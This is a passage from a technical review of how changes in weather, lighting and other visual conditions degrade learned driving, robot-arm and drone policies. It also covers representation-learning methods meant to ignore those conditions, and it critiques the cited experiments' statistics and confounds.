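The outcome also depends on chance during training. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twelve times with different random seeds and found that its success rate in traffic could change by up to 42%. Starting from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs reduced the variation to 38% in dense traffic and 12% in regular traffic. The main comparison repeats the driving test three times but doesn't show how the weather gap varies between training runs, so a six-point gap in one trained network may not appear in the next.

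More data from the same conditions made some results worse. With 100 hours of driving instead of ten, CILRS still succeeded in 99% of episodes on empty streets in new weather, but its success rate in the new town and new weather fell from 91% to 55%, and the share of episodes that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to causal confusion. A stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary the next moment, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, and the car fails to set off again.

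### The car that braked for reflections

In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) give the clearest account of a failure caused by new weather. They first trained an encoder to label parts of the image, including traffic lights, road markings and moving obstacles. They then froze the encoder and trained the rest of the network on its outputs by reinforcement learning.

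One policy, trained in one town and the four standard kinds of weather, completed every route in the 2017 benchmark's new weather. In NoCrash's new weather, in the same town, it completed only 36% of routes on empty streets, 34% in regular traffic and 26% in dense traffic. Its encoder had labelled the sun's reflections on the ground as moving obstacles, and most of the failures were timeouts in which the car braked for a reflection and did not move again.

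The two benchmarks use similar routes, and both include soft rain at sunset. A different choice of weather was therefore enough to reduce a perfect score to a poor one. The encoder had produced useful features for all the weather in its training data, but the new reflections changed those features, and the part of the network that chose actions could not correct them.

Toromanoff and colleagues also report success rates of 100%, 96% and 70% in NoCrash's training weather. Those scores can't be the baseline for measuring the drop in new weather, because they come from an earlier version of the policy that had trained in every kind of weather. Learning by Cheating, a rival system in the same comparison, gives a better idea of the drop, with success rates falling from 97% to 87% on empty streets, from 93% to 87% in regular traffic and from 71% to 63% in dense traffic.

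By then the 2017 benchmark could no longer distinguish the best systems. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists a 100% success rate for Learning by Cheating in new weather in both towns, with and without traffic. A perfect score shows only that a policy can handle the two kinds of weather in the test.

### From Oxford streets to simulated fog

The studies described so far train and test in the same simulator. In *Domain Generalization for Vision-based Driving Trajectory Generation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained on recordings of real driving around Oxford and tested in CARLA with no further training, so every test image looked different from the training images, whatever the weather. They compared six methods on random routes in one town, with and without traffic. The table shows results for four of the methods.

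| Method | Clear noon (%) | Wet, cloudy sunset (%) | Hard rain at sunset (%) | Heavy fog in the morning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 100 | 50 | 35 | 31 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 79 | 31 | 27 | 38 |
| Robust imitative planning | 86 | 78 | 82 | 76 |
| The new method | 94 | 82 | 100 | 79 |

The plain network succeeded on every drive at clear noon, although it had been trained without any simulated images. In the other three conditions it failed at least half the time. Changing the weather inside the simulator therefore hurt its performance more than switching from photographs to computer graphics. This result is the strongest evidence among the CARLA studies that a change in appearance can make a policy fail, although heavy fog also hides the road ahead.

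Two of the methods narrowed the gap considerably. Domain-adversarial training, which is meant to remove any trace of an image's recording conditions from the features, did worse than plain imitation in every condition except fog, so training for invariance does not necessarily make a policy drive better in new weather.

The new method lost some accuracy in familiar conditions. On recordings from Oxford, its planned path was 0.85 m from the driver's on average, compared with 0.60 m for plain imitation. On recordings from CARLA, the new method was closer, at 0.92 m compared with 1.36 m for plain imitation.

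The success rates should be read with some caution. Wang and colleagues don't state how many drives each rate is based on, and it's odd that the new method did better in hard rain than at clear noon. The methods also drove at different speeds. In fog, the plain network averaged 9.9 metres per second and the new method 5.7, so slower driving, as well as better vision, may explain part of the difference in success rates.

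### Five factors in VISTA

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, published in February 2026, separates the conditions in more detail. It uses the simulator VISTA, which builds its scenes from recordings of real drives and recalculates the camera view as the policy steers the car. The study describes each test by five factors:

- the scene, which is rural or urban
- the season
- the weather, which is dry, rainy or snowy
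- the time, which is day or night
- the other road users, which are cars or animals

Most of the policies learned from 14 recordings of a rural road with cars on a dry summer day. The tests changed one, two or three factors. Each configuration had 100 episodes of 200 steps at 30 steps per second, so an episode lasted less than seven seconds. A car can leave its lane in that time, but small errors have little time to accumulate.

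The table shows the average drop in performance when a single factor changed.

| Change | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.15 |
| Day to night | 31.00 |
| Summer to spring | 15.23 |
| Cars to animals | 10.27 |
| Summer to autumn | 9.62 |
| Dry to rain | 6.86 |
| Night to day | 67.4 |
| Autumn to spring | 84.63 |

The paper's summary describes the first two drops as the largest for any single factor, but the drops in the last two rows are far larger. The autumn result is probably weak evidence about the effect of seasons. The only policy that the paper describes as trained in autumn learned from a single recording, so it may have failed in spring because it had so little training data.

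The kind of network made a large difference. The study compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network, which detects small patterns across the image, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. It also tested the transformer with features from three large pretrained vision models, DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, which stayed frozen while the driving part trained. The table gives average success rates in the new conditions.

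| Policy | All new conditions (%) | One change (%) | Two changes (%) | Three changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Transformer | 57.2 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 49.2 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Recurrent network, 16 frames | 47.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| Transformer with DINO features | 84.0 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.4 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
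| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

The fully connected network, which the table leaves out, averaged 36.9%. Pretrained features improved the transformer's average by 27 to 31 points but made it slower. The plain transformer needed about 17 milliseconds per decision, DINO about 2.4 times as long and CLIP about four times as long. BLIP-2 took 2.36 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres, so it is too slow for a road and can drive only in a simulator that waits for each decision.

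All three policies with pretrained features stay above roughly 85% under three changes, but under two changes CLIP falls slightly short and DINO is at 81.9%. The paper says that such policies stay above that level in both cases. Scores for the policies that use 16 frames fall less with the first change, mainly because they start so low, though the paper describes these policies as more resilient. They succeed only 61% and 59% of the time in their own training conditions, while the plain transformer and the convolutional network reach 100%.

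### Is night really worse than rain?

The drops of 31% for night and 7% for rain don't reliably show that light matters far more than rain, because the two figures appear to come from different policies. The night figure averages over policies of very different quality. The rain figure matches a single result in the paper's detailed table, in which a policy with BLIP-2 features scored 93.1% on a rainy urban road after training in three conditions, including a dry urban road.

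Policies with BLIP-2 features and only the standard summer training scored 7.9 points lower at night than during the day. Night and rain are therefore almost equally harmful to policies with the same features. The paper may still be right that moderate rain is relatively benign, but its evidence does not show that rain is more benign than darkness.

The individual scores of the BLIP-2 policy trained only on the dry summer day also reveal what lay behind its averages.

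| Test condition | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rural, winter, snow, day | 99.1 |
| Rural, spring, dry, day | 98.2 |
| Rural, summer, dry, night | 92.1 |
| Urban, summer, dry, day | 60.6 |
| Urban, summer, rain, day | 80.7 |
| Urban, summer, dry, night | 84.8 |

On rural roads by day, this policy stayed at or above 96% in every season and type of weather tested. On urban roads, it scored 24 points higher at night than by day. Darkness is unlikely to have made the same street easier to drive. VISTA's scenes come from recorded drives, so the urban night recordings may show different streets from the daytime ones, with gentler bends or less traffic. Changing only the lighting label could therefore also change the road, and the measured effect of light would include the effect of that road.

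This also complicates the paper's findings on combined changes. It reports an average drop of 28.6% when the setting changes from rural to urban and from day to night together, which is smaller than the drop for either change alone. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together causes a drop of 81.0%. The paper concludes that some changes partly cancel out and others make each other worse. Both results could also come from differences between the recordings or the policies. The spring-trained policy that the paper describes learned from only five recordings and had no pretrained features, so its heavy losses need not come from an interaction between season and light.

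The averages for one, two and three changes come from different sets of tests, so they don't form a simple scale of difficulty. For the BLIP-2 policy, they cover five, seven and three conditions respectively. Its average rises from 87.6% at two changes to 89.8% at three, but that doesn't mean a third change helped.

### Which training conditions helped

The study also trained the plain transformer separately on five recordings from each of three conditions. Across all new conditions, the summer policy averaged 52.4%, the winter policy 50.9% and the spring policy 45.4%. When only one factor changed, the winter policy scored 97.95%, against 77.0% for spring and 65.5% for summer. The paper concludes that training in snow gives the strongest protection against single changes. But only one condition in its detailed table differs from the winter training in a single factor, with animals replacing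 the cars. The 97.95% score probably comes from this one test, in which neither the weather nor the light changed.

The benefit of more data is also smaller than claimed. According to the paper, increasing the number of recordings from five to 14 improved the average by 11.8 points, but the five were from spring and the 14 from summer. Between summer policies, the improvement was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A policy trained on one autumn recording averaged 51.5%, more than the policy trained on five from spring. The content of the recordings seems to have mattered at least as much as their number.

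Adding a second training condition had mixed effects. When the BLIP-2 policy trained on rural summer nights as well as days, its score rose from 60.6% to 70.1% on urban roads by day and from 84.8% to 89.2% on urban roads at night. But its score fell from 86.2% to 80.8% on a rural road at night with animals, even though it had now trained at night, and fell by 1.7 points in the original training condition. The lower rural night score suggests that training in both light and dark did not simply teach the policy to ignore the light.

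### What current benchmarks leave out

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers about 100 papers, still lists generalisation across environments as an open problem. Widely used tests do not always show which changes in the environment cause a policy to fail. Bench2Drive, a common benchmark for recent driving systems, has 220 short routes in CARLA with varied traffic situations, towns and weather. Its detailed scores group the routes by driving skill, such as merging, overtaking and giving way. A policy that fails in rain may lose points, but the score won't show that rain was the reason. Grouping the routes by weather would not fully isolate its effect, because roads and traffic also differ between routes.

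A cleaner test would keep the street, the traffic and the starting position fixed, drive each route once in every kind of weather, and report the results for each kind separately. It would also repeat the training with several random seeds. CARLA has offered the necessary weather controls since 2017, but experimenters would still need to check whether its simulated rain changes the tyres' grip as well as the camera images.

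## What robot experiments have measured

A robot arm on an indoor bench allows something close to that test. An experimenter can change the lighting while keeping the table, objects, gripper friction and task the same, then reset the scene and repeat the attempt. The dynamics p(s' | s, a) don't change, so any drop in success comes from the change in the images. Rain on a road changes both the images and the dynamics, because it darkens the asphalt and makes it slippery.

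Two practical problems remain. Windows and monitors add light that nobody planned, and people rarely put an object back in exactly the same place.

### The Light Cube

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *RoboLight*. They built a frame about 2 metres long, 1.1 metres wide and 1.1 metres high, covered it with light-blocking curtains, and fitted eight lamps with computer-controlled colour and brightness. Inside, a robot arm with seven joints works at a table, with one camera at the side and another on its wrist.

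For each demonstration, a person guides the arm through the task by hand. The arm then repeats the recorded movement under every lighting condition, and plays it backwards after each run to return the objects to their starting places. The resulting recordings are synchronised, so ten seconds in, each shows the same state in different light. In block MDP notation, s follows the same course in every recording and only b differs. The match isn't perfect, because a slightly different grasp can shift everything that follows, so Jin and colleagues also inspect the recordings by hand.

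The real recordings number 2,800, with 200 for each of 14 combinations of task and light. Each task concentrates on one property of the light:

- Stacking a red, a green and a blue cube tests colour.
- Hanging a dark ring on a stand tests direction, because the ring and the stand cast strong shadows.
- Sorting matt, glossy and metallic silver objects tests brightness, from 140 to 1,400 lux.

Jin and colleagues trained a Diffusion Policy from scratch for each task under a single lighting condition and made 20 attempts in each test condition. Under the training light, the policies succeeded in 70% of attempts at stacking, 95% at hanging and 35% at sorting. The researchers then halved the blue part of the lamps' colour, the brightness of the lamps on the right, or the brightness of all the lamps. The table shows how many of the 20 stacking attempts got as far as each cube, and the error in the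 policy's estimate of the green cube's position when the gripper closed.

| Light | Red cube | Green cube | Blue cube (complete stack) | Error for the green cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training light | 16 | 14 | 14 | 13 mm |
| Blue part halved | 16 | 8 | 8 | 22 mm |
| Right-hand lamps halved | 11 | 6 | 2 | 27 mm |
| All lamps halved | 10 | 5 | 4 | 19 mm |

Most failures across the tests began when the gripper closed in the wrong place and failed to secure the object. The arm then carried on empty. The light therefore seems to have affected the policy mainly by causing errors in its estimate of where objects were.

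Jin and colleagues report that the colour shift caused the most consistent losses across the three tasks, but on the stacking task it did less damage than dimming the light or changing its direction. An exact test on the stacking counts gives p = 0.11 for the colour shift, 0.004 for the dimmer light and less than 0.001 for the change of direction. The two larger losses are too big to put down to chance, but 20 attempts are too few to establish which kind of light change is worst. The training light for stacking was an unusual purple with no green in it, which must have made the green cube look very dark.

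In the SO-101 study, by contrast, a Diffusion Policy did about as well in light 11.5 times dimmer. The difference is most likely due to the cameras. Cowling's cameras adjusted their own exposure, while Jin and colleagues set exposure and white balance from a calibration before each recording session, so a dimmer lamp in the Light Cube probably gave the policy a darker image.

### Lighting compared with other changes

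Several studies have compared lighting with other changes, because a policy that handles new lighting is of little use if it fails whenever the camera is knocked. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a simulated benchmark with 19 tasks and 11 factors of variation, and also tested policies on a real arm. They ranked the factors by how hard they were to generalise to, and the order was consistent between the simulator and the real robot. This is a good reason to take simulated rankings seriously, at least when the same researchers design both tests.

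*The Colosseum* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the next large benchmark, tested five manipulation models on 20 simulated tasks with 14 kinds of change. Changes in lighting, the target object's colour and the number of distracting objects lowered success the most.

Most tests since then have used vision-language-action models, networks that turn images and a written instruction into robot actions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated arm. The lighting changes affect intensity, direction, colour and shadows. *DIVA* (2026), a later study that uses the same benchmark, reports that 1,142 of the benchmark's 10,030 task variants change the lighting and that each evaluation runs every variant once. The table gives the drop in success for each kind of change, calculated from the published *LIBERO-Plus* results.

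| Change | Average drop (points) | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Sensor noise | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Light | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background texture | 23 | 3 | 65 |

The object layout category includes variants that add distracting objects and variants that move the target. For five of the models, Fei and colleagues found that extra objects made only a marginal difference. Moving the target hurt performance much more, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where to reach.

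Newer models show the same pattern with smaller losses. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports on a model that succeeded in 96.75% of the unchanged tasks, 94.9% of the light variants and 94.1% of those with a new background, but only 65.7% of those with a new camera viewpoint. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% for light, 93.3% for background and 69.7% for camera. In *ΔWAM* (2026), success fell from 98.2% on unchanged tasks to 86.8% for light and 60.9% for camera, so changes in light still cause problems for some new models. The last two papers test their own methods. *RoboSeed* also cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so lower camera scores don't prove that models are more robust to changes in light than to equally difficult changes in viewpoint.

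### The camera on the wrist

Lighting changes affected the ten models unevenly, which the averages don't show. Five lost less than 15 points, while OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, whose only camera is fixed, lost between 50 and 72. Fei and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the wrist camera, whose close view changes less when the lighting changes.

They tested this idea by blacking out images. When they blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the fixed camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, so the wrist view alone is often enough to finish a task. But the experiment doesn't show that the wrist view is unaffected by lighting, and in the SO-101 study the wrist camera's images darkened more than the front camera's.

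Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one with a wrist camera and one without, provide a better comparison. When the light changed, the version with the wrist camera lost 11 points and the other lost 27, so the camera reduced the loss by about 16 points. The original OpenVLA lost 72 points using the same single view as the version without a wrist camera, so most of its loss must have another cause, such as its design or training.

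*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) found a similar divide among ten policies in another simulator, CALVIN, where an arm carries out up to five instructions in a row. It varied the light's direction, colour, and ambient and diffuse strength, with one neutral and one warm version. The two policies without a camera on the gripper, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, lost about 22 points each, while the other eight lost four points on average. The models and their training also differ, so the camera may not explain the whole gap.

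### Why the rankings differ

In Pakdamansavoji's tests, lighting changes reduced performance as much as a camera shift did. The averages below are for his ten policies, with each change already in place when the instruction begins.

| Change | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 16 |
| Target object moved | 12 |
| Table and furniture recoloured | 10 |
| Camera shifted | 8 |
| Light | 8 |
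| Distracting objects added | 7 |

Each policy had up to 180 cases for each change. Every changed run has a matching run that shares all its actions up to the instruction in question, which removes much of the noise found in other tests. The drops understate the damage. In about a quarter of the cases with a purely visual change, the change never took effect, usually because the robot had already failed, and these cases count as no loss.

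Most of the difference from LIBERO-Plus comes from the camera. Pakdamansavoji turned the fixed camera by about one degree, or by up to 1.4 degrees with a slight lift and a wider field of view. When the change came during the movement, the weaker shift lowered the score by about two points and the stronger one by about nine. A ranking of such changes depends on the sizes the experimenters chose, and a lighting change in lux can't be matched to a camera turn in degrees. A more useful test would increase each change in steps and report the level at which the policy starts to fail.

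Studies also differ in what they call a "distractor". In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) put distracting objects directly in the path of a simulated two-armed robot. Success fell by 9 to 13 points for the three models they tested, even though half of the training demonstrations had included such clutter. The arm has to move around these objects, which changes the right action, so they are not a nuisance factor in the sense used here, unlike an extra object at the edge of the table, which changes only the image.

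By contrast, Li and colleagues' light changes did not appear to lower success. For each attempt, they multiplied the light's colour values by a factor between 0.4 and 1.8 and switched directional light and shadows on or off. They report combined results for light, blur and small image shifts on 12 tasks of medium difficulty. Average success rose slightly, from 41% to 44% for X-VLA, from 50% to 53% for π0 and from 65% to 69% for π0.5. They also tested each change separately on π0.5, and none of the visual changes lowered its success.

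The rise is probably due to chance. If each condition had the study's usual 20 attempts per task without clutter and 20 with it, the baseline comes from 480 attempts, and a four-point difference is within the expected variation. A loss as large as those in LIBERO-Plus would still have been obvious. The training data, 16,000 demonstrations from four furnished environments, may be one reason for the better result. Rewording the instruction lowered these models' scores by 6 to 8 points, so they were more sensitive to language than to light. Fei and colleagues found their models fairly insensitive to wording, but further tests showed that some of them largely ignored the instruction.

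The timing of the change also matters. When the light in CALVIN changed during a movement, the average loss was about five points instead of eight. Pakdamansavoji found the same for visual changes in general. When he kept the scene changed but returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction, the advantage of a mid-movement change disappeared for all ten policies. A robot that has nearly reached a cup when the lamp goes off has less of the task left to do using the altered image. Most benchmarks set the new light before the first movement, which is the harder case.

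### Coloured lamps on a real robot

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, tested a real two-armed robot with three cameras under different lighting. Their model writes a short plan, generates an image of the next stage of the task, and uses that image to choose its actions. They trained it on 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks and made 20 attempts per task in normal light. They then made 25 attempts per task under coloured light, five each under blue, red, pink, green and warm white lamps.

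| Task | Thinking VLA, normal light (%) | Thinking VLA, lamps (%) | π0.5, lamps (%) | π0, lamps (%) | UP-VLA, lamps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a cup | 90 | 68 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Place two cubes | 85 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Arrange lettered blocks | 90 | 48 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| Make breakfast | 70 | 52 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Complete an equation | 90 | 68 | 56 | 40 | 0 |

Thinking VLA's average across the tasks fell from 85% to 63% under the lamps. It still did better than the three other models on every task, but its own developers ran the test, and it already had part of that lead in normal light, where it beat π0.5 by ten points on each of the two longest tasks. On the equation task, π0.5 must therefore have fallen from 80% to 56%, a loss of 24 points, while Thinking VLA lost 22. On the breakfast task, π0.5 lost 32 points and Thinking VLA lost 18. Thinking VLA may be more robust to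 changes in light, but comparing only the scores under the lamps makes the difference look larger than it is.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the generated image gives the policy a steadier view, because they had altered the training images for that part of the model. They add that the written plan may be important, since UP-VLA also predicts images and did badly. They tested the model without the plan or the image only in normal light, so both explanations remain open.

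Coloured light cut success by 42 points on the task with lettered blocks. It cut success by 22 points on the equation task, which uses numbered blocks, and by the same amount on hanging a cup. They also say that coloured light hit both block tasks particularly hard, but that is true only of the lettered blocks.

### Strange light and ordinary light

Unlike a dim white lamp, a red lamp can make a blue block look the same as a black one, because it emits little green or blue light for the block to reflect. White balance can't recover a colour that the lamp never produced. If the task depends on telling those blocks apart, the images no longer show which is which. Jin and colleagues note the same danger in their stacking task, where an object can nearly disappear when the light matches its colour.

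The model π0.5 shows how much the kind of light matters, because four teams have tested versions of it.

| Study | Change of light | Usual light | New light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowling, real arm | 519 to 45 lux, with automatic exposure | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Li and colleagues, simulated | Light from 0.4 to 1.8 times normal, averaged with blur and image shifts | 65% | 69% |
| Pakdamansavoji, simulated | New direction and colour of light | 74% | 71% |
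| Lu and colleagues, real robot making breakfast | Coloured and warm white lamps | 60% | 28% |

Each team trained its own version or chose its own released one, and the tasks differ, so the rows aren't a controlled comparison. Still, they suggest that an office with half its lamps off is a much milder test than a workspace lit in solid red or green. Results from coloured lamps are useful for finding weaknesses and for places that have such light, such as theatres or greenhouses, but they are poor estimates of how often a household robot would fail in the evening.

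Ordinary shadows can severely disrupt a robot policy. When Jin and colleagues dimmed the lamps on one side, the stacking policy almost stopped working. A desk lamp or low sun through a window changes a scene in the same way. Automatic exposure helps little because it adjusts the whole image and can't brighten only one side of an object. Experiments that only raise and lower the room light may therefore miss a common cause of failure.

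### What a few attempts can show

Real robots are slow, so these studies run few trials. Lu and colleagues made five attempts at each task under each lamp, and even five successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. Five attempts are too few to tell whether red light is worse than blue. Combining the five lamps gives 25 attempts per task, enough to confirm the drop in success on the lettered blocks (p = 0.004) but not the drop on the cup, from 18 of 20 to 17 of 25 (p = 0.15).

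With 20 attempts, an observed success rate of 70% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. A test this small can detect a large drop, such as the fall from 14 complete stacks to two in the Light Cube. But it can't show that a policy is robust to lighting, because even a policy with a true failure rate of 17% could succeed 20 times in a row.

Simulators can run far more attempts than real robots. The 94.9% for light in *RoboSeed* comes from the benchmark's 1,142 light variants, which narrows the uncertainty to between roughly 94% and 96%. That range accounts only for chance variation between attempts, not for how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the model, or whether a simulated lamp resembles a real one. Using the same object positions in each condition, as Cowling did with his ten ball positions, is an easy way to learn more from a small number of real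 attempts.

### Drones outdoors

Outdoors, other conditions change along with the light, so experiments lose the main advantage of the bench. *Deep Drone Racing* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) limited the problem by using a network only to find the next gate in the camera image, while a conventional planner and controller flew the drone towards it. The researchers trained the network in simulation with random changes to the illumination, the background and the gates, then flew a real drone without further training. The system coped with changes in the light and in the appearance of the gates. A change of light can still cause errors in locating the gate, but it can't change the rules for flying there.

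In *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained networks to perform the whole task of flying towards a target by copying a human pilot. A liquid neural network has units whose states follow differential equations, and the input affects how quickly each unit responds. When tested in other seasons and surroundings, the liquid networks transferred better than the other network types tested. The researchers attribute this to the liquid networks learning the task itself and discarding irrelevant features.

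These flights are closer to real use than a bench test, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of light. The leaves, the ground and the height of the sun all change between summer and winter, so a success or failure can't be attributed to any one of them. In later work, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) trained liquid networks in a realistic simulation of an indoor scene and flew them outdoors on a real drone. Several researchers worked on both studies. An independent comparison with policies that use large pretrained vision models, which did best in the VISTA driving tests, would show how much of the benefit comes from the liquid design.

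## Training a representation to ignore the conditions

Researchers can add a term to the loss (the number that training reduces) that penalises dependence on the weather, the lighting or the background, rather than rely on the network's design to discard irrelevant features. Some of these terms make the representations from different conditions statistically alike. Others train the network to keep only what helps predict rewards and the effects of actions, or to find relationships that hold across all the conditions compared.

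Most of the experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks in which simple robots run, walk or balance a pole. Experimenters replace the plain background with pictures or video, which leaves the physics unchanged.

### Hiding the background from a classifier

In *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues train an encoder against a second network, the domain classifier. The encoder turns each image into 50 numbers, and the classifier predicts from them which of four training backgrounds the image has.

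1. The encoder turns a batch of images into vectors z.
2. The critic, a network that estimates future reward, uses z to make its estimates. Its squared error is the loss L_Q.
3. The classifier gives each background a probability. Its loss is L_D = −ln P(y | z), where y is the true background. With four equally common backgrounds, blind guessing gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.
4. The classifier changes its weights to reduce L_D.
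5. The encoder changes its weights to reduce L_Q and to increase L_D.

In steps 4 and 5, the classifier is trained to reduce its loss, L_D, and the encoder to increase it. To allow this, a gradient reversal layer between the two networks passes z to the classifier unchanged but multiplies the gradient that comes back by −λ. The encoder therefore reduces L_Q − βλL_D, where β sets the weight of the classifier's loss. Because an untrained classifier gives noisy gradients, Li and colleagues raise λ from 0 towards 1 over the first million steps. It reaches 0.46 after 100,000 steps and 0.99 after 500,000.

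Li and colleagues trained policies on four still backgrounds and tested them on two new ones, which differed in colour and in the shape of their lines. Their method scored higher than two strong baselines on the new backgrounds in all four tasks, and took about 15% longer to train than the simpler baseline. They then tested the same policies on video backgrounds. In the running task, one baseline lost 74.1% of its reward on the video whose features lay furthest from its training features. The new method lost 23.5% on the video furthest from its own training features. Each result averages only three training runs. The researchers mention brightness and contrast as reasons for the work, but changed neither in these tests.

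### Why identical features can force mistakes

A classifier can fail to identify the condition only if the features have the same overall distribution in every condition. This is a problem when the distribution of correct actions differs between conditions.

Suppose braking is right in 40% of a car's daytime frames but only 10% of its night frames, because the roads are emptier at night. If the features have the same distribution by day and by night, the policy must brake in the same share of frames, q, in both. It is then wrong in at least 40% − q of daytime frames and at least q − 10% of night frames. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 30%, and more data or a larger network can't lower that bound. For example, a policy that brakes in 25% of frames is wrong at least 15% of the time in each condition.

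A perfectly aligned encoder, which gives each state the same vector in any light, would not make these mistakes, but adversarial training penalises it. If the car should brake in 40% of day frames and 10% of night frames, a classifier could guess "day" whenever the car should brake and "night" otherwise. It would be right in 40% of the day frames and 90% of the night frames, or 65% overall with equal numbers of each. The encoder could lower that figure to 50% only by making it harder to distinguish states that call for braking from states that don't.

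In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019), Zhao and co-authors proved a general lower bound on error for decisions with two options. The error rates in the two conditions sum to at least ½(d_Y − d_Z)². Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of correct answers in the two conditions, d_Z is the same distance for the features, and d_Y must be at least as large as d_Z. For the braking example the bound is less than 5%, compared with 30% from the direct argument, but it also covers features whose distributions match only partly.

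The problem was probably mild in Li and colleagues' experiments, because the same robot practised the same task on every background and so met a similar mix of states. Recordings of real driving rarely have that balance. An uneven mix of situations could explain why policies trained on the Oxford recordings mostly did worse with domain-adversarial training than with plain imitation, but the study did not test this.

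### Replaying the same actions in every condition

Han and colleagues avoid the problem by matching representations only on data in which the states also match. In their method, aligned sampling, they record a sequence of actions in one environment and repeat it in each of the others. If the environments share the same starting state and the same nearly deterministic dynamics, step 20 of every run shows almost the same state with a different appearance. The share of frames in which the car should brake is then the same in the data from each environment.

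Two terms in the loss use these runs. The first is

L_MMD = ‖ average of ψ(Φ(x)) in environment e − average of ψ(Φ(x)) in environment e' ‖².

Here Φ is the encoder and ψ is a fixed random function that expands each vector, so that matching the averages also matches other properties of the distributions. Both averages cover the same action sequences. A useless encoder that turns every image into the same vector would make this term zero, so the second term, L_DIFF, pushes the representations of different states apart. It is the negative of the average squared distance between the representations of random pairs of images from the same environment.

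Han and colleagues added both terms to Skew-Fit, a method in which a simulated robot arm practises reaching goals given as images. Skew-Fit trains its encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the image. Han and colleagues also gave the decoder each image's environment number, so it can reconstruct the background even if the representation doesn't store it. About 15% of the training data came from replayed actions and the rest from ordinary exploration, which finds new states faster.

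They trained in three environments with different backgrounds, desk surfaces and objects, and tested in new ones, some with video backgrounds. The table gives the average final error over seven training runs. The last column shows the error of a plain policy trained and tested in a single environment, which is a rough lower limit.

| Task | Plain Skew-Fit, new environments | With aligned sampling, new environments | Plain Skew-Fit, one environment |
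|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (distance of the hand) | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Open a door (angle) | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.057 |
| Push a puck (distance) | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| Pick up an object (distance) | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

Aligned sampling removed between 53% and 64% of the error above that limit. In the door task, Han and colleagues also applied the matching term to ordinary data, without replayed actions. That policy learned poorly even in its training environments because the encoder gave different states similar representations, as in the braking example.

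Replaying actions is easy in a simulator but impossible on a public road, where the traffic is never the same twice. For a robot arm on a bench, the difficulty is somewhere between the two. The Light Cube's synchronised recordings are the kind of data that aligned sampling needs, although Jin and colleagues did not use them for that purpose.

### What the generalisation bound covers

Han and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse a learned policy can do in a new environment than the best invariant policy. They measure the difference between two policies by the largest gap in the probability that they give to any set of actions, averaged over the images. The limit is the sum of four terms:

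- the average difference between the learned policy and the best invariant one in the training environments
- λ, the difference that remains even for the closest policy that the encoder allows, measured in the training environments and the new one
- δ, the largest mismatch between any two training environments, as it appears to policies that use this encoder
- the distance between the new environment and the nearest distribution in a set that the training environments determine.

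A perfectly aligned encoder produces the same vectors in every training environment, so δ disappears. The part of λ that concerns the training environments also disappears, leaving the ordinary training error and two quantities that depend on the new environment.

Those two quantities determine whether a policy trained at noon and in rain will work at dusk, and aligning noon with rain does not control them. Han and colleagues say both are hard to quantify in general, but show that, under extra assumptions, an upper limit on both is proportional to how much the representation of a state changes in the new environment. In their experiments, this change shrank in new environments as well as in the training ones. The case for alignment in unseen conditions therefore depends on those measurements, which did not include a change of lighting.

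### Grouping images by their consequences

With replayed actions, the encoder can learn which images show the same state. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) instead infer this from rewards and the effects of actions. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), builds on bisimulation, an older idea about when two states are equivalent.

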